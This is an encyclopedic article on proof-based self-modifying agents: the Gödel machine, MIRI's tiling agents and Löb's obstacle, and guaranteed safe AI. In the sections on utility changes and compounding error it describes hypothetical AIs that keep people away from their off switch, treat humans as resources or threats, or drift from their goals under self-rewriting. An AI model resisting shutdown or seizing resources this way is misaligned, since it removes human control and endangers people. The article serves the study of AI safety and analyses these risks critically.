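# Proof-based self-modifying agents and provable AI safety: the Gödel machine, tiling agents and guaranteed safe AI

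## Formal proof, self-modification and the two research programmes

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions and can change its own code or write the code of a replacement. In proof-based designs, the agent may make such a change only after it has found a mathematical proof that the change is good. Two research programmes developed this idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the IDSIA institute in Switzerland and the Technical University of Munich, proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. From 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors like themselves. Since 2024, a larger group of scientists has argued for guaranteed safe AI, which requires mathematical guarantees about AI systems whether or not they rewrite themselves. All of this work relies on a few ideas from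 logic.

### What a formal proof is

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms together with fixed inference rules that yield new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. The last statement in the list is a theorem. A program can check a proof line by line, but finding one is much harder. Schmidhuber (2003) notes in *Gödel Machines* that a search which generates all proofs in order of size needs time exponential in the length of the proof it is looking for.

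Take a short program that receives a whole number n and returns n² + n. Does it always return an even number? A tester can run it on the inputs 0 to 999 and will see a thousand even results. A proof takes three steps:

1. n² + n equals n × (n + 1).
2. Of two neighbouring whole numbers, one is even.
3. A product with an even factor is even.

The argument covers every n, including numbers that nobody will ever type in.

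An altered version of the program also adds n divided by 1,000, rounded down. The extra term is zero for inputs 0 to 999, so this version passes the same thousand tests. For the input 1,000 it returns 1,001,001, which is odd. Only the original program has a proof that its output is always even, because the altered version's is not. If the tester had drawn a thousand inputs at random from the range in which people will use the program, and all had passed, the tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 inputs in that range give an odd result. That is enough for many purposes, but it applies only to that range and that way of sampling.

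The three steps of the proof assume whole numbers of any size, but a processor's integers have a limited range. An equally short proof shows that n² + n is never negative, yet on a typical processor that stores signed numbers in 64 bits, an input of 3.1 billion overflows and gives a negative result. A theorem about the machine therefore needs axioms that describe the machine, and Schmidhuber includes them. One of his sample axioms states that the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, goes up by one in each cycle as long as no overflow or jump occurs.

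A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound system is consistent, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true, but a consistent system can prove falsehoods. Suppose someone adds the axiom "this processor never overflows". This need not cause a contradiction, because such a processor is conceivable. But the system will then prove that the program never returns a negative number, although the program does return one on the real processor.

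Another limit remains whichever axioms are chosen. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of this kind that contains basic arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. He adds that this should not worry anyone, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". This is persuasive only to someone who already accepts nothing less than proof, since people adopt software changes every day on the strength of tests, and many of those changes are improvements that nobody has proved.

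With Gödel's method, a formal system can also express statements about its own proofs. He gave every formula and every proof a number, so checking whether a given number encodes a proof of a statement φ becomes a calculation. "Some number encodes a proof of φ" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, which logicians abbreviate as □φ and read as "φ is provable". The box is called the provability operator. □φ and φ are different statements, though they are easily confused. In the example, φ is the claim that the program always returns an even number, while □φ is the claim that there is a list of formulas that proves φ.

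Someone who believes that the system is sound will infer φ from □φ, the statement that φ is provable. The soundness schema expresses that belief inside the system, as the collection of all statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem of 1955, a system cannot in general prove these statements about itself. This limit becomes important when an agent has to rely on proofs that its successor has not yet found.

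### Utility functions and successors

A rewrite can be called "good" only by some standard. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, starts from the thermostat, which turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72 and so steers the room towards 73. A thermostat has a goal only in the sense that its wiring produces this behaviour. A utility function makes the goal explicit by assigning a number to each possible state of affairs, with higher numbers for better ones. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds the results for each option and compares the totals. A 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 has an expected utility of 9, and a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 20 has an expected utility of 10, so an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the second.

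Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ], summed from τ = time to τ = T

Here s is the state of the machine, including its software, and Env is the state of its environment. The reward at step τ is r(τ), a number the machine receives as input, such as a penalty when a robot bumps into an obstacle. The sum runs from the current step to T, the machine's last step. E_μ is the average over the environment's possible reactions, weighted by a probability distribution μ that the machine need not know exactly. Computation can reduce the reward, so a long search for a proof is worthwhile only if it leads to a larger gain.

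Any program that can write to the memory where its own code sits can modify itself. Most programs that learn only adjust the numbers that govern their behaviour, while the algorithm that makes the adjustments stays as its programmers wrote it. Schmidhuber calls such algorithms "hardwired", and wanted a machine that could revise every part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Yampolskiy (2015) writes that computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since the field began, and surveys the types of such software and the limits that the theory of computation places on them.

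Instead of modifying its own code, an agent can also build a second agent, perhaps on better hardware. The difference matters little for safety, which depends on the behaviour of whatever is running afterwards. The term "successor" covers both the modified agent and the new one. A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change, and it may consist of a proof, a test or a statistical estimate.

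### From Good's remark to guaranteed safe AI

The idea of machines that improve themselves is nearly as old as the name "artificial intelligence". Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, trace it to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its best-known passage, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, defines this as a machine that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion"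 would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, he writes, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good did not develop the proviso further. Eliezer Yudkowsky took it up in 2001 at the Singularity Institute, later MIRI. He used the term "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and he held that a designer must plan for this property to survive drastic changes in the system's intelligence, world-view and architecture. He meant this as an engineer's caution, not a forecaster's. A cautious estimate of a toll bridge's revenue, he points out, assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. As a safeguard, he wanted a design that could recover from its programmers' mistakes.

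A year later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The essay contains an early form of the contrast between tests and proofs. He writes that evolution selects designs purely by induction on the cases organisms have already met, with no deductive reasoning about which circumstances might change. He also expected the first self-improvements to be modest, with a weak AI working on small parts of itself against clear performance measures that its programmers supply.

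Schmidhuber released the first version of *Gödel Machines* on 25 September 2003 and the fifth in December 2006. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It rewrites itself once it has proved the target theorem, which states roughly that making the change now has higher utility than continuing as it is.

MIRI's work on the subject began to appear in 2013, when Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft on tiling agents. The name refers to a repeating pattern in which each agent builds another that resembles it. GreaterWrong's *Tiling agents*, a short encyclopedia entry, describes the problem as one of trust, since the original agent needs a way to know that later generations will keep to its objective. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda listed the issue among its open problems, and in January 2015 MIRI's *New report* announced their review of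 the results.

Guaranteed safe AI got its name in May 2024, though it brings together several older proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the approach by a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

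*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) continues the work on tiling, sketching basic results for agents that maximise expected utility and do not depend on proofs. Meanwhile, self-improvement has become ordinary engineering practice. The survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists language models that revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite the software around them.

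### Three aims

The Gödel machine is a theory of optimal problem solving. Schmidhuber complained that people still had to invent each better algorithm and prove its worth, and he wanted the machine to do both. The user supplies the utility function u, and the design works the same way whether or not u counts harm to bystanders, so it accounts for safety only if someone writes safety into u.

MIRI wanted an agent's goals to survive self-modification. A self-improving agent has to judge a more capable successor without being able to predict each of its actions, since an agent that could predict them would already be as capable. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. Proof seemed a promising model because a proof can cover a whole class of actions without listing them. In the same announcement, MIRI called it unlikely that real agents would run on proofs alone, but defended proof as the best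 formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess to explain the strategy. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player that searches the full tree of possible moves. Nobody can build that tree, but the description gave programmers the concepts behind practical chess programs. By this standard, the impracticality of proof-based agents is only a minor objection to the tiling work. A more serious objection would be that the results don't carry over to agents that reason in other ways.

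Dalrymple and colleagues want bounds on the harm an AI system can cause. Their guarantee may be a formal proof that the system always meets its specification, an upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation. Regulators could then limit how many accidents of a given size may happen per year. Extensive testing can also produce such figures. In the group's example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But they note that this inference would no longer hold if other drivers grew used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. They therefore want the guarantee to rest on an explicit model of the car's surroundings.

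Suppose the control program of a warehouse robot proposes to replace its own route planner. Under Schmidhuber's criterion, the program makes the change if it can prove that switching now brings more expected reward than carrying on with the current planner and searching for better changes. The tiling-agents approach requires that the robot with the new planner pursue the same goals and hold its own successors to the same standard. A guaranteed-safe design requires a bound on the chance that the robot strikes a worker, given a model of the warehouse. A planner could pass any one of these checks and fail the others. For example, it might earn more reward by passing closer to people if the reward function doesn't account for them, or it might preserve goals that were carelessly chosen.

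Each of the three proofs would also depend on premises it does not establish, such as the description of the hardware, the model of the warehouse or the soundness of the formal system. What does a proof guarantee, then, and under what conditions?

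## The Gödel machine: rewriting itself only after a proof

In *Gödel Machine*, a Serious Science lecture for a general audience, Schmidhuber explains that any conventional computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software, and that it can still compute only what other computers can. The software contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal. Any guarantee that a proof gives about a rewrite depends on those axioms.

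### State, software and utility

The machine has a single life of T time steps, or cycles, and nobody need know T in advance. The hardware carries out one elementary operation per cycle. The state s is a string of bits that holds everything inside the machine at a given moment, including its storage, its registers and its position in the running program. The environment has a state of its own, Env. A fixed function F, which stands for the hardware, gives each new state:

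s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

F can describe a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or a personal computer. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, adds artificial neural networks with feedback connections, where the software is an initial pattern of activity in the network.

Within s, the variable *time* holds the clock, x holds inputs from the environment, y holds outputs such as a robot's control signals, and p holds the software. The initial software, p(1), contains a problem solver e(1), which interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher, neither of which has to be good. The problem solver can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm (a method that learns from rewards), and it keeps working while the searcher looks for something better.

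The machine tries to maximise a utility function u, normally its expected reward from now until T. Schmidhuber also allows functions based on worst-case rather than average reward, or on reward per unit of time. In one of his sample tasks, the machine has to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the proof. In another, a robot needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends when the tank runs dry, when the robot falls off a cliff, or after 100 years at the latest.

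### The six kinds of axiom

The proof searcher works in a formal system that Schmidhuber calls A. Besides the usual rules of inference, A contains axioms of six kinds.

| Axioms about | What they fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes s from one cycle to the next | The instruction pointer goes up by one unless an overflow or a jump occurs |
| Rewards | The cost of every instruction and output, and the value of certain inputs | Total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18, which only outside inputs can change, read 11 |
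| Environment | How the surroundings may react to the machine's outputs | The reactions follow an unknown probability distribution μ from a known set M |
| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, calculus, probability theory, statistics and the handling of bit strings | The standard textbook axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of s in the first cycle, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 read 010 in cycle 1 |
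| Utility | The function u | u is the expected sum of future rewards |

The axioms about the initial state must include a full description of p(1), and p(1) can contain this description without an infinite regress. A program can include a routine that prints the program's own text, and the searcher can use such a routine to produce any axiom about p(1) when a proof requires it.

The programmer has the most freedom in choosing the axioms about the environment. M, the set of distributions the environment might follow, may contain every distribution that a computer could calculate, only environments in which the current input reveals everything relevant, or a single, completely predictable environment. These assumptions let the system prove statements about uncertain events. In Schmidhuber's sample theorem, if certain bits have given values now, then at some point in the next 15,597 cycles a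 particular input pattern will have a probability above 99.8 per cent, whichever distribution in M is the true one. A narrow M makes such theorems easier to prove but is more likely to leave out the real world. Any proof about an agent's surroundings has this weakness.

### One rewrite, step by step

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It runs small programs called proof techniques, which write them. A proof technique can read any part of s, including the software p, and has its own scratch area for temporary results. Only six instructions can alter the proof under construction or touch the proposed rewrite. Suppose that the software of a warehouse robot contains a slow subroutine within its proof searcher, and that a proof technique hits on a replacement that runs twice as fast. The rewrite would go through like this:

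1. The technique writes a short program into its scratch area. When run, this program will overwrite the slow subroutine with the fast one. The instruction set-switchprog(m, n) copies bits m to n of the scratch area into a variable called switchprog, which holds the proposed rewrite.
2. With get-axiom(n), the technique appends the n-th axiom to the proof. It needs axioms about the initial state to describe the old subroutine, and axioms about the hardware to work out how long each version takes.
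3. With state2theorem(m, n), it adds facts about the present. This instruction reads bits m to n of the current state and enters their contents as a theorem with a time label.
4. With apply-rule(k, m, n), it applies the k-th rule of inference to theorems m and n and appends the result. If the rule doesn't fit, the searcher interrupts the technique. The instruction delete-theorem(m) frees storage by removing a theorem that the proof no longer needs.
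5. Once the last line of the proof seems to be the one it was after, the technique calls check().

Since no other instruction can add a line, a false step cannot get into the proof, and nobody has to verify the finished proof separately. Only state2theorem is unusual, because it turns an observation into a theorem without deriving it. Schmidhuber justifies this by arguing that the computation so far has already shown the statement to be true, and that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. Because a value may change while the machine reads it, the instruction first checks whether the requested bits will stay constant, and does nothing if they won't. It also allows for its own running time, so a call in cycle 7,770,000 might return a theorem about cycle 7,775,555.

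When the technique calls check(), the instruction tests whether the last line is a target theorem. In full, a target theorem reads:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in s, initially 0, that records whether the machine should hand control to switchprog. The sign ⊕ replaces the switchbit in the state at time t₁ with the value shown. This substitution is necessary because the theorem compares both values, but in a fully determined machine the bit will have only one of them at t₁. The left side is the utility of running the rewrite at t₁. The right side is the utility of leaving p unchanged while the searcher keeps looking for other rewrites.

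The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because matching the proof against the machine's real state takes time. If the proof's last line has the right form, check() works out whether it can still set the switchbit before the clock reaches t₁. If it can't, it exits and the rewrite does not happen. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock has passed t₁, and transfers control to switchprog. Nothing else can set the bit or start switchprog. Once it has control, switchprog can overwrite nearly everything in the machine, including the axioms, the proof searcher and check() itself. It cannot change parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

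The technique only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, without calculating either. In the warehouse case, a proof could show that the faster subroutine saves time in every later search and that installing it takes a negligible fraction of the machine's remaining life.

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine change itself when it can prove that the change makes things no worse. His example is an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 pm, when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should set off now and settle the details later. The relaxed version also means that the machine may accept changes that leave u the same, however they affect things that u leaves out.

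### How the proof searcher shares out its time

Schmidhuber's searcher goes through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of generating all proofs in order of size, because a short program can sometimes write a very long proof. His method, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), builds on Leonid Levin's Universal Search. BIOPS assigns every technique w a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions and w is l instructions long, P(w) can be K^(−l), so each additional instruction divides the probability by K.

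The search runs in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In phase i, the searcher runs each technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, then erases what it wrote before starting the next. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for one step. It gets two steps in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Since the probabilities add up to no more than 1, running the techniques in phase i takes at most 2^i steps.

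Suppose a technique w would find the proof in f steps. It gets that many steps in the first phase i in which 2^i reaches f/P(w), and all the phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4f/P(w) steps in total. If w needs f(k) steps on tasks of growing difficulty k, the search therefore needs at most a constant multiple of f(k) steps, written O(f(k)). In this sense the search has an optimal order of complexity, since it is slower than the best technique only by a constant factor.

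The factor can be enormous because it contains 1/P(w). In a language with 16 instructions, a technique 50 instructions long has a probability of 16^(−50), so 1/P(w) is about 10^60. Even if that technique needed only a thousand steps, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take on the order of 10^45 seconds to finish it, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Schmidhuber makes the same complaint about two earlier systems by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The algorithm HSEARCH solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it, apart from an additive constant that does not depend on the input. A related system, AIXI(t,l), aims to maximize reward and begins by examining all proofs up to a chosen length. Schmidhuber says the slowdowns in both are typically far more than 10^1000, and that neither system can reduce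 them because its proof searcher is hardwired. A Gödel machine can replace its searcher as soon as it proves that the replacement is worthwhile. It can even start with one of Hutter's systems as its problem solver.

But the first rewrite still has to come from the original searcher, with the original constant. Later searches can be faster if the first rewrite leaves the searcher intact, because the machine can then store the successful proof technique and spend half of its next search on techniques that begin with it. To speed up the first search, Schmidhuber proposes adding useful theorems to A as extra axioms, so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. At the end of the paper, he leaves open the practical question of which theorems to add. The constant thus depends on how much the programmers already know, and the mathematics of the search is of little help with that.

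### The Global Optimality Theorem

The paper's central result is that, for any formalisable utility function u and assuming that A is consistent, every rewrite the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal. This means that starting the current switchprog has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later. In this sense, the machine avoids getting stuck with a mediocre rewrite, as a program that accepts the first improvement it finds might.

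The proof is short. At t₁ the machine can either run the current switchprog or let the searcher continue generating proofs and rewrites until it finds a better one. The second option therefore includes every rewrite the searcher might still find, possibly infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were the better choice, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be larger, and the machine could not have proved the inequality.

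Suppose the warehouse robot has 100 hours left and its planner earns 10 units of reward an hour. Rewrite A would raise this to 12. If the robot waits, its searcher will find rewrite B in an hour, and B earns 15 an hour, so waiting is worth 10 + 99 × 15 = 1,495 units. If A deletes the searcher, the robot never finds B and switching is worth only 100 × 12 = 1,200. The target theorem for A is then false, even though A beats the present planner. If A leaves the searcher intact, the robot still finds B after an hour, switching is worth 12 + 99 × 15 = 1,497, and the target theorem is true. The machine would rarely know that it was about to find B, so a workable proof would have to rest on something more general, for instance that switching to A uses almost no resources and leaves the searcher untouched.

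People often asked Schmidhuber what prevents a later rewrite from doing damage, given that the first one may replace the proof searcher. He answered that u covers the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that the first rewrite is useful must account for all the later rewrites it makes possible. The machine therefore needs no separate proofs about improving the way it improves itself. This makes the first proof demanding, because it must cover software that will act on proofs nobody has found yet. Whether Löb's theorem allows a machine to prove such things about itself became a point of dispute.

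The theorem also guarantees less than the word "optimal" suggests. It assumes that A is consistent, but the argument needs the target theorem to be true. A machine with the false but consistent axiom that its processor never overflows could prove a rewrite useful, install it and then fail at the first overflow. Schmidhuber evidently takes the axioms to be correct descriptions of the machine and its world. For physical hardware, which makes errors, he proposes a version in which the machine's theorems hold only with a certain probability. This removes some inconsistencies, because a failed prediction does not contradict the axioms if its probability was below one, but the probabilities still have to be right.

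Optimality is also relative to the initial proof searcher. The machine compares switching now with waiting for this searcher to find another rewrite, and a poor searcher makes waiting less attractive. If the searcher would find nothing else within the machine's lifetime, the machine accepts any provable improvement, even one far worse than the best possible rewrite. Finally, the theorem is relative to the utility function u, so it guarantees nothing about what u does not measure.

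### Changing the utility function

The utility function is part of the software, so the machine can rewrite that too. Schmidhuber allows this only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. He says the machine could not switch to a bogus function that would give it huge rewards in the near future, because the target theorem counts only rewards under the function in force at the time.

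The machine could accept a change if, for example, the new function took less time to compute and led to the same decisions in every situation the axioms allow for, because the machine could use the time it saved to earn reward. If the axioms leave out something that does happen, the old and new functions may disagree about it, and by then the machine will be using only the new one. Schmidhuber's rule is weaker than the one sought in the tiling-agents work, in which a successor keeps the original goals, because it allows the goals to change whenever the change would increase reward.

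The design doesn't protect the proof requirement either, so the machine keeps its proof searcher only as long as it is useful. In what Schmidhuber calls uninteresting environments, where the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one action for ever, the machine may delete the searcher along with most of its other software. In general, he thinks the machine is more likely to speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs.

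He also sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not extend its own hardware. With a known lifetime of 100 years, it might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster computers out of the physical resources around it. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it is one for solving problems. But other people's need for those resources would affect the machine's choice only if u included it. Similarly, the petrol robot's reward grows with its lifetime, so if its axioms described an off switch, it might find a proof in favour of software that kept people away from the switch.

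### The stated limits and Schmidhuber's replies

Schmidhuber notes that the machine must ignore useful rewrites when it cannot prove they are useful, and that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it can never prove any target theorem. He also cites Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program because every program that solves them has a much faster alternative.

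Another objection starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, except for trivial properties that all such functions have or none do. On an extreme reading, only trivial improvements would be provably useful. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about functions on infinite domains, whereas a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. This is logically correct, since one can find out what a program does on deterministic hardware, for a bounded time and with known inputs, by running it. But that may take as long as the life that the machine is trying to improve, so limited time and storage remain an obstacle. Schmidhuber acknowledges this too, noting that a realistic machine gains nothing from improvements that it cannot prove within its own limits.

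Some people doubted that formal proof makes sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber answered that the axioms can include probability theory, and that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about random environments. This establishes that the machine can reason about uncertainty, but not that anyone can write down a set M that contains a real warehouse. Another objection was that automated theorem proving is very hard, and that the systems of the day needed human help at decisive points. He replied that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem on map colouring, already depended heavily on computers.

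Schmidhuber accepts these limits, rather than having the machine try out each rewrite, because a full trial is impossible in lifelong learning. The value of a behavior is the reward it brings over the rest of the machine's life, so properly testing one candidate would use up that life and leave no time to test another. A proof can sometimes predict the result of such a test in a small fraction of the time.

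Schmidhuber's group had earlier built a system that did not use proofs. Its success-story algorithm checked from time to time whether each self-modification had increased the long-term rate of reward, and undid those that had not. Schmidhuber reports that learners using this algorithm solved a complex task in a partly observable environment with far more possible states than most in the literature. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because measuring past success does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes, but the success-story algorithm had run on a computer and produced results.

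### Attempts to build one

In his 2006 essay *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementations of the Gödel machine existed yet, and that they would probably require a thoughtful choice of initial axioms and proof searcher. The main attempt to build one came from Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in his group. The two described their progress in a short paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks.

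They found the original specification awkward to program. It defines utility as a sum over time steps, which is hard to compute for a program whose future behavior is not yet determined. The target theorem refers to the switchbit but not to the rewrite it triggers. The specification also doesn't make clear how the machine's state should represent the environment, the distribution μ, the lifetime and the rewards.

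Their solution uses continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation describes what a program is still going to do. The continuation of a program might be "run A; then, if B yields true, run C, otherwise run D". Until B has run there is no point in spelling out C or D, so the description grows only as far as it has to. The utility function now takes two arguments, a state s and a continuation c, and adds up the expected rewards instruction by instruction until nothing remains to be done. The new target theorem is:

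u_s̄(s, {wait until t; switchprog()}) > u_s̄(s, {scheduler()})

The scheduler alternates between the problem solver and the proof searcher, so the right-hand side stands for carrying on as usual. The rewrite now appears on the left, and the switchbit is gone. The subscript s̄ marks the state that does the evaluating, while s is the state being evaluated. The utility function and the reward function always come from s̄. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber explain that if they came from s, the machine could rewrite its utility function arbitrarily, and the optimality result would fail. The model of the environment comes from s, because the machine must be able to update it as it learns.

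A machine can look for such a theorem in two ways. It can generate theorems from the axioms until one matches the target, as in the original design. Or it can start with a candidate rewrite, set a time t far enough ahead, and run both continuations on a copy of its state until it proves or disproves the inequality or runs out of time. The second method is closer to a sandbox trial than to a derivation from axioms, but it has to establish the same result. The "family" in the title includes both methods and mixtures of them.

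Steunebrink and Schmidhuber argued that building a Gödel machine is not as hard as it may seem. They wrote that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because the searcher might take half of the processor's time and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. They added that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program, which considerably weakens the claim that the addition is always harmless. A second account of the work, *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, followed in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Wang and Goertzel.

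By October 2013, the project had a working platform called Sleight, which Steunebrink described in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). Steunebrink was collaborating with MIRI at the time. Sleight consisted of a compiler, which translated programs written in Scheme, and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that ran the translated code. Programs could inspect and change their own code and variables while running, and could interrupt themselves at about 50 million points per second on an average desktop computer. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine. Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection at any time solved.

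The proof side was much less advanced. Steunebrink was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs, so that a program running on it could reason about them. These rules correspond to the hardware axioms of the 2003 design, and without them a searcher cannot prove anything about a rewrite. He mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they normally assume that the object they reason about does not change. In a Gödel machine, that object is running code with limited time and memory, and it contains the prover. Neither the 2011 paper nor the interview reports a rewrite that a machine had proved useful and then carried out. Later work has tended to keep the name but not the method. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, for example, judges its rewrites by tests instead of proofs.

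Steunebrink was not counting on proof alone. He told Muehlhauser that he was "not too optimistic" about starting an ultimate algorithm and waiting for it to succeed. He expected people to have to spend a lot of time with such systems as they grew, testing them occasionally, as schools do with children, and correcting them where necessary. He was also working on AERA, an architecture meant to grow in this way from a small initial program.

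## The argument for demanding proof before an agent builds its successor

Schmidhuber wanted proofs because fully testing a single rewrite would take the machine's entire lifetime. MIRI's researchers wanted them because they expected a self-improving agent to change itself a great many times, and they doubted that anything weaker than proof could keep its goals intact throughout.

### Tiling

In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe tiling agents as agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. A tiling agent applies its own decision rule to a proposed successor, and the successor passes. This approval matters as much as the similarity, because a computer virus also makes near-copies of itself but has no standard by which it could reject one.

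An agent should check how its successor will choose later versions, as well as whether the successor has the right goals. Suppose version 1 of the warehouse robot's software keeps the robot at least a metre away from people. It accepts a version 2 that also keeps this distance but will install any version 3 that drives faster. Version 3 may then come too close to people. Version 1 should therefore require version 2 both to keep the distance and to impose this same two-part requirement on its own successor. If every check is correct, all later versions keep their distance, by mathematical induction. Version 1 doesn't need any information about the design of version 1,000, which may use techniques that nobody has yet invented.

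LessWrong's entry on the term describes how this trust could arise in a deterministic logical system whose agents all share the same axioms. The first agent would prove that any conclusion its descendants reach will be true. Löb's theorem blocks this proof because it prevents a formal system from proving its own soundness schema.

### Trusting a player without knowing its moves

The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. The entry *Vingean reflection* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible moves. From this they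 could conclude that it would search effectively for winning moves.

If Deep Blue's programmers had been able to predict its every move, they could have played as well as it did. They believed instead that it would make each move because its search had rated that move highest. Work on tiling agents turns this into a rule. A proof about a successor may refer to its actions only in general terms, such as "for every action the successor takes", and may not rely on knowing a particular one.

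The same problem arises for an agent that never rewrites itself. A chess program deciding whether to think for another minute can't predict what that thinking will produce, but it should continue only if it expects the thinking to be aimed at winning.

The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility maximisation, violates the principle, as MIRI pointed out when it announced its 2015 report on the subject. If one of the agent's options is to switch on a cleverer successor, the outcomes depend on what the successor will do, and the theory assumes the agent can predict that.

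Deep Blue had also played Kasparov in 1996 and lost. The programmers were right that it was trying to win both times, but that did not guarantee the result. They had no proof that the program would play well, and relied on their understanding of the search and on practice games. The example therefore supports the principle but does not show that proof is needed. Whether proof is needed depends on how reliable the trust has to be.

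### The compounding-error argument

The fullest statement of MIRI's case is an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein, who was then researching mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, starts from Good's intelligence explosion. She argues that most goals a computer could have would be dangerous if the computer became powerful enough. One that wanted to calculate as many digits of π as possible would see people as a source of atoms for more computers, and as a threat, because they would try to stop it. An AI with good goals must therefore still have them after all its self-improvements. Her argument that this takes proof has four premises:

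1. The agent will rewrite itself very many times, perhaps billions.
2. Even a small chance of going wrong at each rewrite adds up to a large chance over the whole sequence.
3. Nobody can find out by experiment whether a rewrite is safe, because the question is how the agent will behave much later, when it is far more capable.
4. The confidence must therefore come from abstract reasoning, and formal proof checked by machine is the only known kind that is reliable enough.

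The second premise is arithmetic. If each of n changes has an independent chance p of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n. With a million changes and an error chance of one in a million, this is about 37 per cent. Fallenstein says that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for 99 per cent confidence in the whole sequence, which matches the formula for a billion rewrites.

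| Number of changes | Chance of at least one error, at one in 1,000 per change | At one in a million | At one in 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.005% | below 0.000001% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 63% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1% |

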